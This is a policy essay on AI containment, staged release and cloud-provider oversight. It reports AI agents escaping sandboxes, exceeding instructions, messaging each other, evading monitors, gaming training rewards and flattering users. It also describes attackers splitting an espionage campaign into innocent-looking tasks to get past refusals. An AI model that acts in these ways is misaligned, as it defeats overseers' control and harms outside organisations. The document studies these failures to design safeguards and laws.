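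Those who doubt that a sandbox can contain the model point to how quickly agents find new ways out. Over a few weeks, OpenAI's agents found several previously unknown flaws in the same service, one after another. Any useful sandbox has to let something through, such as packages, test results or the model's own instructions, and the software that handles this traffic will have flaws. If agents find them faster than people repair them, each patch will contain the model for less time than the last.

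*Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) describes someone else's test, in which GPT 5.6-Cyber tried to break out of a common virtual machine. The model succeeded often enough to convince the tester that an "off-the-shelf VM is not enough". The post doesn't give the number of attempts, so it is better evidence that such escapes can happen than of how often they would.

A comment below the post quotes what appears to be another passage from the same tester. According to this passage, the agent failed to escape Firecracker, a stripped-down virtual machine designed for security, although it crashed the computer and might have escaped with more time. If this is right, the choice of virtual machine matters a lot, and the result is much stronger evidence against ordinary sandboxes than against sandboxing in general.

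In an earlier case, in April 2026, Anthropic instructed Claude Mythos Preview to try to escape from a restricted environment, and it did. It then went beyond its instructions by publishing details of what it had done, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026). The researcher in charge found out from an unexpected email.

Green says he assesses other people's arguments, but the events he collects suggest that containment is not yet a solved problem. In late September, a month after publishing its plans for tighter isolation, OpenAI paused further training of its newest internal model because an agent had got past network limits and contacted an outside chatbot.

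In July, Anthropic thought the set-up was more to blame for its incidents than the model's aims were. By the end of August, it also blamed the models' tendency to explain away evidence that the targets were real and their willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. It later admitted that its pre-release audits "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe.

The two sides disagree more about future containment than about past breaches. Basic precautions would probably have prevented the breaches of summer 2026, but a company has to apply them correctly in every one of hundreds of thousands of runs, against agents that are improving. None of these incidents involved an agent confined to physically separate machines. They are therefore no reason to think containment is impossible, but they are a fairly good reason to distrust any single software barrier.

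Using independent barriers makes escape much less likely. If an agent has a 1 in 100 chance of getting through each of two independent barriers, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through both. If both barriers depend on the same internal service, the chance may still be close to 1 in 100. At OpenAI, network limits at first stopped an agent that had taken over the machine around its sandbox, but the agent then found another route through a service that both barriers depended on.

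### Tempting agents to leave

No barrier is certain to hold, so it matters whether a model that finds a gap will use it. On 24 November Anthropic published Siren, a test of this. Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) reports that Siren puts agents in 26 sandboxes, each with a deliberate flaw that is easy to find. The sandboxes range from light separation to full virtual machines. All of them sit inside another, sealed sandbox, so an agent that escapes the first has still not reached the real world.

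Anthropic ran more than 1,700 sandbox scenarios on six models, which lacked the safeguards that customers' versions have. In each scenario, the agent gets a routine system administration job, which in some cases it can't finish without leaving the sandbox. Something helpful is outside, such as a password, an important file or an imitation web service. The instructions may stress urgency or ask for a thorough search, but they never permit the agent to leave.

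In 21% to 32% of scenarios, the four newest models looked outside or tried to. They rarely went on to misuse what they found, which Anthropic defines as using it in a way that no reasonable reading of the task would allow. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* gives the rates:

| Model | Scenarios in which it misused what lay outside |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 | 0.6% to 1.6% |
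| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 12.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 25.8% |

Anthropic can't fully explain the improvement. It credits training that discourages crossing boundaries for some of the improvement, but doesn't think this training explains Mythos 5.2's results. The newer models also suspected a test more often, in 43% to 67% of scenarios compared with 29% and 36% for the two older models, so some of their restraint may disappear when they don't suspect one. Anthropic says the rates do not estimate how often this would happen in real use.

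The models left the sandbox 68% to 96% less often when their instructions described it and set out six rules, including one to stop and report if the task needed access they didn't have. With these instructions, the newest left in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, but Mythos 5 still left in nearly a quarter.

Anthropic also gave the agent a tool for reporting a flaw to the people who run the sandbox. The tool alone lowered the rate at which agents left the sandbox by 7 to 33 percentage points. When the agent could also see whether another model had already reported the flaw, the newest models left in 1.1% to 10% of scenarios. The tool gives an agent facing an impossible task an option other than failing or finding a workaround.

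These results make the dilemma at the start of this section less severe. Testers can switch off the classifiers that stop a model from hacking and still tell it which computers it may hack. OpenAI similarly found that attacks on the surrounding infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it reran its hacking puzzles with the instructions and software that customers get. The experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI designed them after the event.

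But a rule that nearly every agent obeys does not reliably contain them when a company runs thousands of agents. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands in July. If each agent independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaving its sandbox, and a company runs 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one leaves is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^20,000, or about 86%. One escape may lead to more, because at OpenAI the agents that found a way out told the others.

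Siren also can't show how hard it would be to contain a model in a more secure sandbox. Its flaws are deliberately easy to find, so it measures whether a model will exploit them. Darya Kaviani, one of the researchers who led the work, expects models to keep getting better at finding unknown flaws, which would make their willingness to leave such flaws alone more important.

### What the two companies paused and changed

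On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind the attack and of models derived from it. It removed the shared package service from the affected research environment and adopted the layered isolation described earlier, with two separate sets of network limits. It also uses its own models to look for weaknesses and is building tools to halt every test of a given kind at once.

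OpenAI believes that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But the company is judging with hindsight, and it improved the monitor by studying this incident. An alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, which they didn't do on 27 June.

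Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day its review found the first suspicious transcripts. It later paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some were still paused at the end of August. When a new classifier detects an agent trying to escape or unexpectedly gaining internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched recent internal tests and found agents exploiting several mistakes in its sandboxes, but none that had led to a break-in to an outside system.

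Both companies also traced part of the problem to training. OpenAI found that its models had earned rewards for reaching answers in unintended ways, and did so more often as training went on. Anthropic deliberately chose 80 tasks that allowed cheating and trained a model on them. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several released models did anything as severe. Anthropic doesn't think cheating in training is the only cause, but the experiment suggests that better training tasks would make sandboxes easier to defend.

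Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to use a sandbox that, by default, has no internet access and connects only to the model itself. Before each evaluation, the testers should check these settings, confirm that the task has a solution, and have the model try to break out, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. The instructions must say "You should not access the internet" rather than that there is no access, since a false claim gives the model a reason to think that whatever it reaches is fake. A monitor should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end any run that goes out of bounds.

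The requirement that every task be solvable addresses a clear cause of the OpenAI attack, but it may force testers to drop the hardest problems, because they can be sure a task is solvable only if somebody has solved it. Those problems are the ones that would reveal an unexpected jump in ability.

### What a testing law would have to say about the test site

A law that required hacking tests without specifying where to run them could increase the danger it was meant to reduce, because more companies would run models with their safeguards off, some for the first time. Simon Willison, a software developer, called such tests "a spectacularly risky business" after Anthropic's disclosure.

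The law would need an isolation standard, which should specify a result instead of a product. If it required only a virtual machine, the one that Schneier's tester defeated would comply. It could require at least two barriers that share no software, no route to outside systems unless the test needs one, and a new check before each set of runs. Anthropic's practices are a reasonable first draft, though the company wrote them for its own contractors and could relax them at any time. A regulator would have to update the standard as models improved.

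Live monitoring should cover every run, because reviewing a sample afterwards is too slow and misses rare breaches. The logs need to be out of the agents' reach, given what METR found in the transcripts. Developers must also take care when they monitor training, because a model rewarded for runs that raise no alarm may learn to avoid the alarm. Anthropic changed its classifier for this reason before using it in training.

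OpenAI's on-call staff could have stopped the test on 27 June, so giving someone the power to stop it would not have been enough. A law could instead require developers to stop a test whenever an agent crosses a boundary, and to get approval from someone outside the team running the test before restarting it. False alarms would then interrupt a lot of harmless work. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for showing that an alarm is false seems a sensible compromise, and the company is working on systems that would end a test automatically if nobody responded to the alarm.

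If developers had to report only incidents that caused serious harm, the reports would come too late. The warning incidents in May and June did little visible damage outside OpenAI, but they were the best chance to prevent the attack. Airlines and air traffic controllers report near misses for the same reason. A law could require developers to report confidentially to the regulator whenever an agent gets out of a sandbox, and to immediately notify anyone whose systems it reaches. Anthropic told the affected organisations three days after it identified the breaches, and the first two it contacted had not noticed them.

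According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to establish in serious cases which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived anyone or worked together, and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. A full inquiry could take weeks or months, so METR suggests that a narrower one could publish the basic facts first. In July, OpenAI decided which questions the investigators could ask. A legal right of access would prevent a developer from doing that.

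These duties would have to apply to everyone who runs a model with reduced safeguards. Anthropic's breaches happened at a contractor's site, and UK AISI is a public body, so a rule that applied only to developers would have missed both. The duties would also have to cover training whenever the model has tools. OpenAI's agents first left messages for one another during training runs in May, more than six weeks before the hacking tests in which they set up the July message board.

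## What staged release and monitoring catch that tests miss

Sandbox tests cover only the situations that testers thought to build. Supporters of gradual release expect real users to produce the others, so they want developers to release a model early, in small steps, and correct it as problems appear. OpenAI is the best-known advocate of this approach, which it calls iterative deployment.

OpenAI writes in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a single jump. In that case, developers could only practise by treating weak systems as though they were dangerous. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and it concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It argues that the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from people using the current one, and that gradual release gives society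 time to adapt.

After two years of giving outside developers access to its early models, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most.

OpenAI paused the internal deployment of its long-running 2026 model. It found that the model could get around a restriction through a series of steps that each looked acceptable, which its existing tests had missed. The company built new tests from these failures and found that a model that did better on them also behaved better in real use. It also added a monitor that follows the whole task. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and it judged everything they missed to be minor.

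OpenAI gives no counts, so outsiders cannot tell how large the improvement was. Its own staff also found these failures before the public had the model. The episode is good evidence for letting a small, closely watched group use a model, but much weaker evidence for releasing it early to the public.

### The public as test subject

One objection to staged release is that it makes the public the test subjects. Patients in a drug trial agree to take part after doctors tell them the known risks, but someone who opens a chatbot may not know that the developer changed the model that morning. People and organizations that never use the model may also be harmed, as Hugging Face was, and nobody asks for their consent.

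Supporters of staged release can reply that even a company that tests for another year must still release the model to its first real users, and if the tests have missed something, it is better for 10,000 people to discover it than 500 million. This is a good argument against releasing a model to everyone at once. It is less convincing when another month in the sandbox could have found the same problem, because the early users then take a risk that the company could have removed.

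Developers can partly answer the objection by asking for volunteers, and OpenAI has planned an opt-in trial stage for some updates. But volunteers can't consent on behalf of a hospital whose network an agent attacks. A law could limit the first stage to volunteers and make the developer pay for damage to anyone else.

OpenAI's argument also depends on each model resembling the last. A company that had only watched GPT-5.5 in use would have had little reason to expect the supply-chain attacks that UK AISI saw from GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI accepts that lessons from earlier models are "not definitive" for later ones, and that it may have to limit a riskier model to trusted users.

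### How a stage works

Suppose the company with the coding agent wants to release a new version. It gives the new version to a random 1% of its customers and leaves the others on the old one, so that it can compare the two groups. It tracks how often its monitors stop a task, how often customers undo the agent's changes, and how many customers report lost files or leaked passwords.

Before the stage, the company writes down which results would let it continue and which would make it stop, so that nobody can easily explain away a bad result later. To be able to roll back, it must also keep the old version ready and have enough computing power to move every customer back to it.

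Monitoring can also stop a single task without withdrawing the model. The monitors on Astra do this automatically when an action looks unauthorised. OpenAI may then ask a ChatGPT or Codex user to review the action, while a task running through its API ends. OpenAI admits that some of these interruptions will stop harmless work.

Monitors can miss harmful behavior too. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors when OpenAI instructed it to carry out certain sabotage tasks without detection. Astra may never do this unprompted, but a release stage without alarms is weaker evidence of safety if the model can avoid triggering them.

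### The harm before a halt

Suppose one conversation in 100,000 goes wrong. By the 3/n rule, testers would need about 300,000 clean runs to rule out a failure rate that high, so the developer could easily release the model without seeing the problem. Suppose also that the developer's monitoring flags one in ten of the bad conversations, five flags trigger a halt, and the halt takes a day.

If the developer releases the model to everyone at once and it handles 100 million conversations a day, 1,000 of them go wrong. On average, the fifth flag comes after 50 bad conversations, or 72 minutes. Another 1,000 go wrong while the developer carries out the halt, for a total of about 1,050.

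If only 1% of users have the model, they hold a million conversations a day, of which ten go wrong. The fifth flag still comes after about 50 bad conversations, but now that takes five days. Only ten more go wrong during the halt, for a total of about 60.

The expected number of bad conversations is:

H = k/d + p × N × s × t

In the formula, k is the number of flags that trigger a halt, d is the share of bad conversations that monitoring flags, p is the failure rate, N is the number of conversations a day at full release, s is the share of users who have the model, and t is the number of days the halt takes. The size of the stage, s, appears only in the term for the halt. A smaller stage therefore reduces the harm done while the developer is reacting, but 50 conversations still go wrong before the fifth flag.

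The developer can reduce the harm in other ways, as the table shows.

| What the developer changes | Everyone at once | 1% stage |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,050 | 60 |
| The halt takes an hour instead of a day | 92 | 50 |
| Monitoring flags half of the bad conversations | 1,010 | 20 |
| One flag triggers the halt | 1,010 | 20 |

A developer that can withdraw a model within an hour gets most of the benefit of releasing to 1% of users first, even if it releases to everyone at once. A law on staged release should therefore set a maximum rollback time as well as a size for the first group. Shrinking that group to 0.1% of users reduces the total only from 60 to 51, and the developer waits 50 days for its fifth flag.

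The stage also has to last long enough. If the developer moves on after three days at 1%, monitoring will have produced three flags on average, with about an 82% chance of fewer than five. In that case, the model would go to everyone with the fault still in it. The developer must wait a little over nine days to have a 95% chance of reaching five flags.

In this example, true flags come once in a million conversations. If monitoring also wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a million, half of all flags will be false, so staff have to read each one before counting it. They have to do this quickly, because every hour they take delays the halt.

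### From GPT-2 to Astra

Developers have used "staged" to describe quite different kinds of release. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in four sizes over nine months because it feared people would use the model to produce misleading text. Anyone could download each version, so OpenAI could not take one back and could only decide whether to publish the next. By the last release, the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

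OpenAI now cites GPT-2 as an example of "outsized caution relative to" a system's apparent power. But Miles Brundage, who worked on the release, considers the caution justified by what people knew at the time and fully consistent with iterative deployment. He has a point, since a lack of misuse could mean either that the caution was unnecessary or that it helped.

In 2026 the leading developers staged releases mostly by limiting who could use a model and for what. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* gave Claude Mythos Preview to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The launch partners use it for defensive security work. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that about 150 more organisations later received invitations.

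Anthropic released a Mythos-level model to the public on 9 June. Less than three months earlier, it had considered no existing safeguards sufficient, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The public version, Claude Fable 5, blocks use for hacking and sensitive biology.

OpenAI released Astra's ordinary functions much faster. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the release began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for security work. Business and Pro customers got the model a day later, and Plus subscribers got it a few hours after that, according to 9to5Mac's *GPT-6*. Notebookcheck adds that Plus subscribers could use it for office work and coding but not in the ordinary chat window.

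OpenAI was more careful with Astra's advanced hacking functions, giving them first to a small group of testers that included the US government and organisations responsible for critical infrastructure (Fortune, 2026). eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the standard version refuses advanced requests, such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit (code that demonstrates an attack).

| Model | When | Who got access | To what |
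|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | Anyone | The smallest version, with 124 million parameters |
| GPT-2 | May 2019 | Anyone | 355 million parameters |
| GPT-2 | August 2019 | Anyone | 774 million parameters |
| GPT-2 | November 2019 | Anyone | The full model, with 1.5 billion parameters |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Launch partners and over 40 other organisations | The model's hacking abilities, for defence |
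| Claude Mythos Preview | By early June 2026 | About 150 more organisations | The same |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | The public | A model of the same class, with hacking and sensitive biology blocked |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Some Daybreak organisations | The standard version |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 September 2026 | Business, Pro and Plus customers | The standard version, with limits on some plans |
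| GPT-6 Astra | From September 2026 | Selected testers, with more defenders to follow | Advanced hacking functions |

Astra reached Plus subscribers one day after its first users, which was too short a gap to reveal much. In the worked example, a one-day stage at 1% would have less than a 1% chance of producing five flags. The gap may have helped OpenAI catch crashes and other common faults, but a regulator should not treat it as a safety test.

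Even this short wait annoyed customers. Altman apologised for the staggered rollout, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, and OpenAI offered paying users extra usage for each day they waited. A company that has to apologise for a delay of a day or two will find it hard to voluntarily hold a stage for nine days. A legal minimum length for each stage would at least impose the same delay on its competitors.

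Longer restrictions have a more serious drawback, because they also keep useful tools from defenders. OpenAI checks Daybreak users' identities, requires legal statements about their intended use, and divides them into two tiers. Most defenders start in the Blue tier. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches*, GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 2% of advanced hacking requests for a Blue user and 1.5% for an ordinary user in one internal test, while the specialised model available in the Red tier completed 95%. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some security researchers say Blue's limits leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards.

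OpenAI has since repeated the pattern within the Red tier. On 5 November it gave GPT-6 Cyber, which finds and exploits security flaws, to a few vetted customers and promised it to all approved Red customers over the following weeks, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

Some developers have also stopped between stages. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public in September. On 30 November, Amodei said that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the full internal deployment of one, according to The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. Staging makes such pauses easier because fewer people lose access when a company stops before public release.

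### The flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One of them rewarded the model during training for replies that earned a thumbs-up from users. People sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

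OpenAI then put the update through its usual checks. The results of its offline tests, which run on stored questions, generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people on the old one. The users with the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers had discussed the risk for some time.

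Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers despite their doubts, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was also a poor check for this fault because its measures included thumbs-up ratings, which the new training had just taught the model to earn. Flattery would probably raise those ratings, and a larger trial would only have produced the same misleading result with greater statistical confidence.

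OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It watched users' reactions for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

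Supporters of gradual release can fairly point out that real use revealed the problem within days and that OpenAI could reverse the update. But OpenAI had approved the model after a trial with a small group, and recognised the problem only after completing the rollout. A law that merely required such a trial would have made no difference.

A more useful rule would require the company to record any serious doubts its testers raise and explain in writing why it is going ahead. OpenAI has promised to go further and block a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. It also added sycophancy tests to its release process.

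### The espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on accounts using Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published in November, attributes the activity to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. According to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), the attackers tried to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and sometimes succeeded. Underhill's *Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that the AI did up to 90% of the work.

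The attackers told Claude they worked for a security company and were testing a client's defences. They divided the attack into small technical tasks, so Claude rarely had information about their purpose. A genuine security tester might make the same requests, so the developer would learn little about this kind of deception from counting refusals.

Anthropic detected the campaign because the activity went on for so long. It banned the accounts, told the affected organisations and improved its detection of similar attacks. Monitoring found a form of misuse that testing before release had not prevented, but only after the attackers had got into some of their targets.

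Most of what outsiders know about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its monitoring works. The case also can't show how many similar campaigns went unnoticed. It was not an isolated case, since by September 2026 Anthropic had labeled dozens of other groups in its reports on misuse.

A developer can recognise an attack made up of many innocent-looking requests only if it keeps those requests long enough to compare them. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the company now requires 30 days of data retention by default for its Mythos models. Anthropic is also introducing a system that monitors data in the customer's own storage, which should make the monitoring easier to accept for customers with confidential work.

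### What staging cannot catch

The attackers used Claude Code several months after Anthropic had put it on general sale. Criminals and spies can wait until a model is easy to get, and a vetted early group is designed to exclude them. Months of good behaviour by Apple and JPMorganChase would therefore be weak evidence of how the public will use the same model. A developer can learn more by hiring people to attack the model during the restricted stage, although they will miss attacks they don't think of.

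Early users may also use a model differently from later ones. Security engineers who try a model at work are unlikely to ask it for advice on a divorce. OpenAI says one of its biggest lessons from the GPT-4o episode was how many people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Choosing the first users at random helps, but a random 1% of current customers still leaves out people who will join only once the model is cheaper or better known.

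Some harm takes longer to appear than any stage is likely to last. OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" with GPT-4o and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time (quoted in Willison, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*). Someone who slowly comes to depend on a chatbot may give it excellent ratings throughout. A coding agent could leave a security flaw in a customer's program that nobody finds for a year. A two-week stage will miss damage that takes 90 days to show, however many users take part. To catch it, the developer would have to keep studying the first group long after general release, which few laws on testing before release would require.

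Rolling back a model can't undo the harm it has already done. In the worked example, ten conversations go wrong on average before the first flag gives the developer a reason to stop. This may be tolerable if the fault is flattery, but not if any one of the ten could help someone make a biological weapon or destroy a hospital's records. When even one failure would be unacceptable, the developer has to find the danger in a sandbox or add safeguards that block it before anyone uses the model.

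## What cloud providers can see and stop

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. Many developers rent them from a few cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. These companies know who their customers are, bill them by the hour and can cut them off. Some researchers therefore want governments to use cloud companies to help enforce AI rules, much as they use banks to detect money laundering.

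*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers protect models from theft, record who uses how much computing power, check customers' claims against their actual use, and refuse service to customers who break the rules. Developers would keep their own duties. If a law required the coding agent in the earlier examples to pass a test before release, its developer would still have to get it tested, and the cloud provider would ask for proof before letting it go live.

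Cloud companies can also act more precisely than a government that restricts chip exports. They can limit or end a customer's access at any time, whereas nobody can recall a chip after selling it abroad, as Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*.

### Landlord, host and developer

What a cloud company can see depends on its role. When it rents machines to a developer, it knows who pays, which chips the developer uses and for how long, how much power the machines draw and how much data moves between them. It normally can't read the customer's code, training data, prompts or outputs, because cloud companies design their services to keep these private.

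A cloud company can also host another firm's finished model, as Amazon and Google both do with Anthropic's Claude. Prompts and outputs then pass through a service that the cloud company runs, so the company can filter them, and can store them unless its contract with the customer forbids it. It can't see what happens afterward on the customer's own machines.

A cloud company that releases its own model, as Google does with Gemini, can see everything a developer can, including training records and the results of failed tests. But there is no longer a separate company to check the developer's claims.

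| Role | What the provider can observe | What it can't, and why | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting machines to a developer | Identity, payment, chip-hours, power use, volume of network traffic | Code, data, prompts and outputs, because of encryption and privacy terms | The customer's whole account |
| Hosting another firm's model | All of that for its direct customers, plus prompts and outputs | Stored conversations, if the contract forbids keeping them; whatever customers run on their own machines | A single request, a customer or the model |
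| Releasing its own model | All of that, plus training, internal tests and internal use | Whatever customers run on their own machines | Any of these, and the release itself |

If a customer downloads an open-weight model and runs it on machines rented from a cloud provider, instead of using that provider's hosted version, the provider is only renting out the machines.

### What a landlord can work out

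A cloud provider can use its billing records to estimate the most computation a customer could have done. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip can do at most 10^15 operations a second. Even running nonstop, the chips could do only about 7.8 × 10^25 operations. The customer therefore can't have trained a model above California's threshold of 10^26 operations on those chips, but could have passed the EU's threshold of 10^25.

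The provider can check whether the customer was training a model by looking at how the chips behave. Unlike serving a model to the public, training keeps many chips steadily busy and in constant contact with one another, with little internet traffic. Heim and colleagues cite research in which software used such measurements to distinguish ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy.

A classifier that is right 95% of the time may not be accurate enough to justify reporting a customer to the government. If a provider runs 1,000 large jobs, including five concealed training runs, the classifier will probably find nearly all five, but it will also flag about 50 innocent jobs. The provider would have to ask the flagged customers to explain, as a bank does with an odd transaction. Heim and colleagues add that the research mostly used standardised jobs on a few kinds of hardware, so accuracy in a real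 data centre could be lower.

A more important limit for a testing law is that a cloud provider can't confirm a customer ran a particular safety test unless it sees the customer's code and data. It can check a certificate, but not whether the agent behaved as certified.

A cloud company might at least be able to check that the certificate belongs to the model that is running. Confidential computing lets a chip run a program inside a sealed area that even the machine's owner can't read, and produce a signed statement of what that area contains. An evaluator could record a digital fingerprint of the weights that passed the test. The cloud company could then compare it with the fingerprint of the model serving customers, without seeing the weights or anyone's prompts.

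Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, expects this to take two or three years to become practical. He writes in *Beyond Training* (2026) that the technology exists, but that none of the four companies he studied offers it with its ordinary model services. The fingerprint would also change whenever the developer repaired anything, so the law would have to say which repairs need a new test. The American AI Security Act already has this problem.

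### What four companies offer

Ansari's paper compares what Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offered business customers in May 2026, based on the companies' own documentation.

| Company | Identity and records | Filters on outputs | Sandbox for an agent's tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Bedrock) | Account identity and an audit log | A paid filter that customers can adjust | Left to the customer, who can restrict what each tool may do |
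| Anthropic | Account identity; identity documents in some circumstances | Runs on Anthropic's servers under its usage policy | Left to the customer, with an example to copy |
| Google (Vertex AI) | Abuse-monitoring logs for 90 days as standard, or 60 for certain powerful models | Adjustable for four kinds of harm; fixed for child abuse material and personal data | A sandbox for running code, with usage limits |
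| OpenAI | Abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default; some customers can opt out of storage | A free checking service that the customer's software has to call | Supplied, with files, a command line and installed software |

Ansari says only OpenAI supplies its own sandbox, though the paper also lists usage limits for Google's code sandbox. The difference may be that OpenAI offers a fuller working environment for agents. Amazon and Anthropic leave sandboxing to customers, so a small firm that builds an agent on Claude must set up the kind of boundary that a specialist contractor got wrong in Anthropic's own tests.

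The filters differ enough that a law requiring "output filtering" would mean four different things. OpenAI's free filter works only when a customer's software calls it, although OpenAI also runs its own classifiers on its most capable models. A regulator would have to specify who runs the filter and whether the customer can turn it off.

When one company hosts another's model, customers may face both companies' rules. Google checks images sent to Claude on its platform for suspected child abuse material, in addition to Anthropic's checks. For designated models, including Claude Mythos, Google also logs prompts and replies for 60 days, whatever the developer's policy. A second filter can catch what the first misses, but customers may not know which company blocked a request or whom to ask.

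Ansari concludes that 15 of the 20 controls he examined are already in commercial use in some form, but this is little evidence of how well they work. He rated 13 of the 20 adequate against a user with few resources, but only three against a user with the resources of a state. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement, though a second rater checked seven of them and agreed on five.

Ansari left Microsoft's Azure service out of the comparison because he considers it essentially OpenAI's product with Microsoft's business controls added. But Azure also hosts other developers' models, including one from China discussed below.

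### The proposals and what became of them

Egan and Heim proposed in October 2023 that American cloud companies check the identity of anyone buying enough computing power to train a frontier model. They suggested starting at about the amount used for GPT-4, which would have covered only a handful of customers. The cloud company would establish who owned and ran the customer's business, check the answers against government registries, and ask what the computing power was for. It would report customers with certain warning signs, such as unclear funding or a request for far more power than any existing model needed.

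Banks' experience suggests that a reporting duty for cloud providers would need penalties. American banks had to report large cash transactions from 1972, but regulators didn't enforce the rule and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Customers also learned to split their deposits into amounts below the $10,000 reporting limit.

Egan and Heim also mention that an AI system might try to rent computers, perhaps to copy itself, and that identity checks could prevent this. That risk is more plausible now that agents have escaped. But their threshold for identity checks would be far too high to help, because a large open-weight model can run on about ten chips. A threshold low enough to catch one escaped agent would also cover a great many ordinary businesses.

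The federal government took up part of the idea. President Trump had ordered identity checks on foreign cloud customers on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, according to *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud, Software and Remote Computing Services* (2021). The main concern then was hacking. The Record's *Know-your-customer executive order facing stiff opposition from cloud industry* explains that Chinese and Russian hackers rent American servers to get a domestic internet address, and that the National Security Agency is not allowed to monitor American networks. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added a requirement that cloud providers report foreign customers who trained very large models.

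On 29 January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out both orders. Cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify every foreign customer's identity and report large AI training runs, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). The Commerce secretary could also have restricted customers from particular countries. Unlike Egan and Heim's plan, the rule would have covered foreign customers of any size but no Americans.

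Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the AI reporting duty. The AGORA database of AI laws lists the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* as proposed but not enacted, in an entry based on a March 2025 copy of the rule. None of the 2026 federal measures described earlier gives cloud companies a general duty to check their customers.

California came closer to a rule that covered Americans too. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required operators of large computing clusters to check customers before selling them enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. Operators would have had to learn each customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. They would also have had to keep records for the attorney general and be able to promptly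 shut down the machines the customer was using.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting mainly that it singled out models for their size and cost instead of the risks of how people used them. That objection had little to do with the bill's duties for operators of computing clusters, but SB 53, the law California passed a year later, left those duties out.

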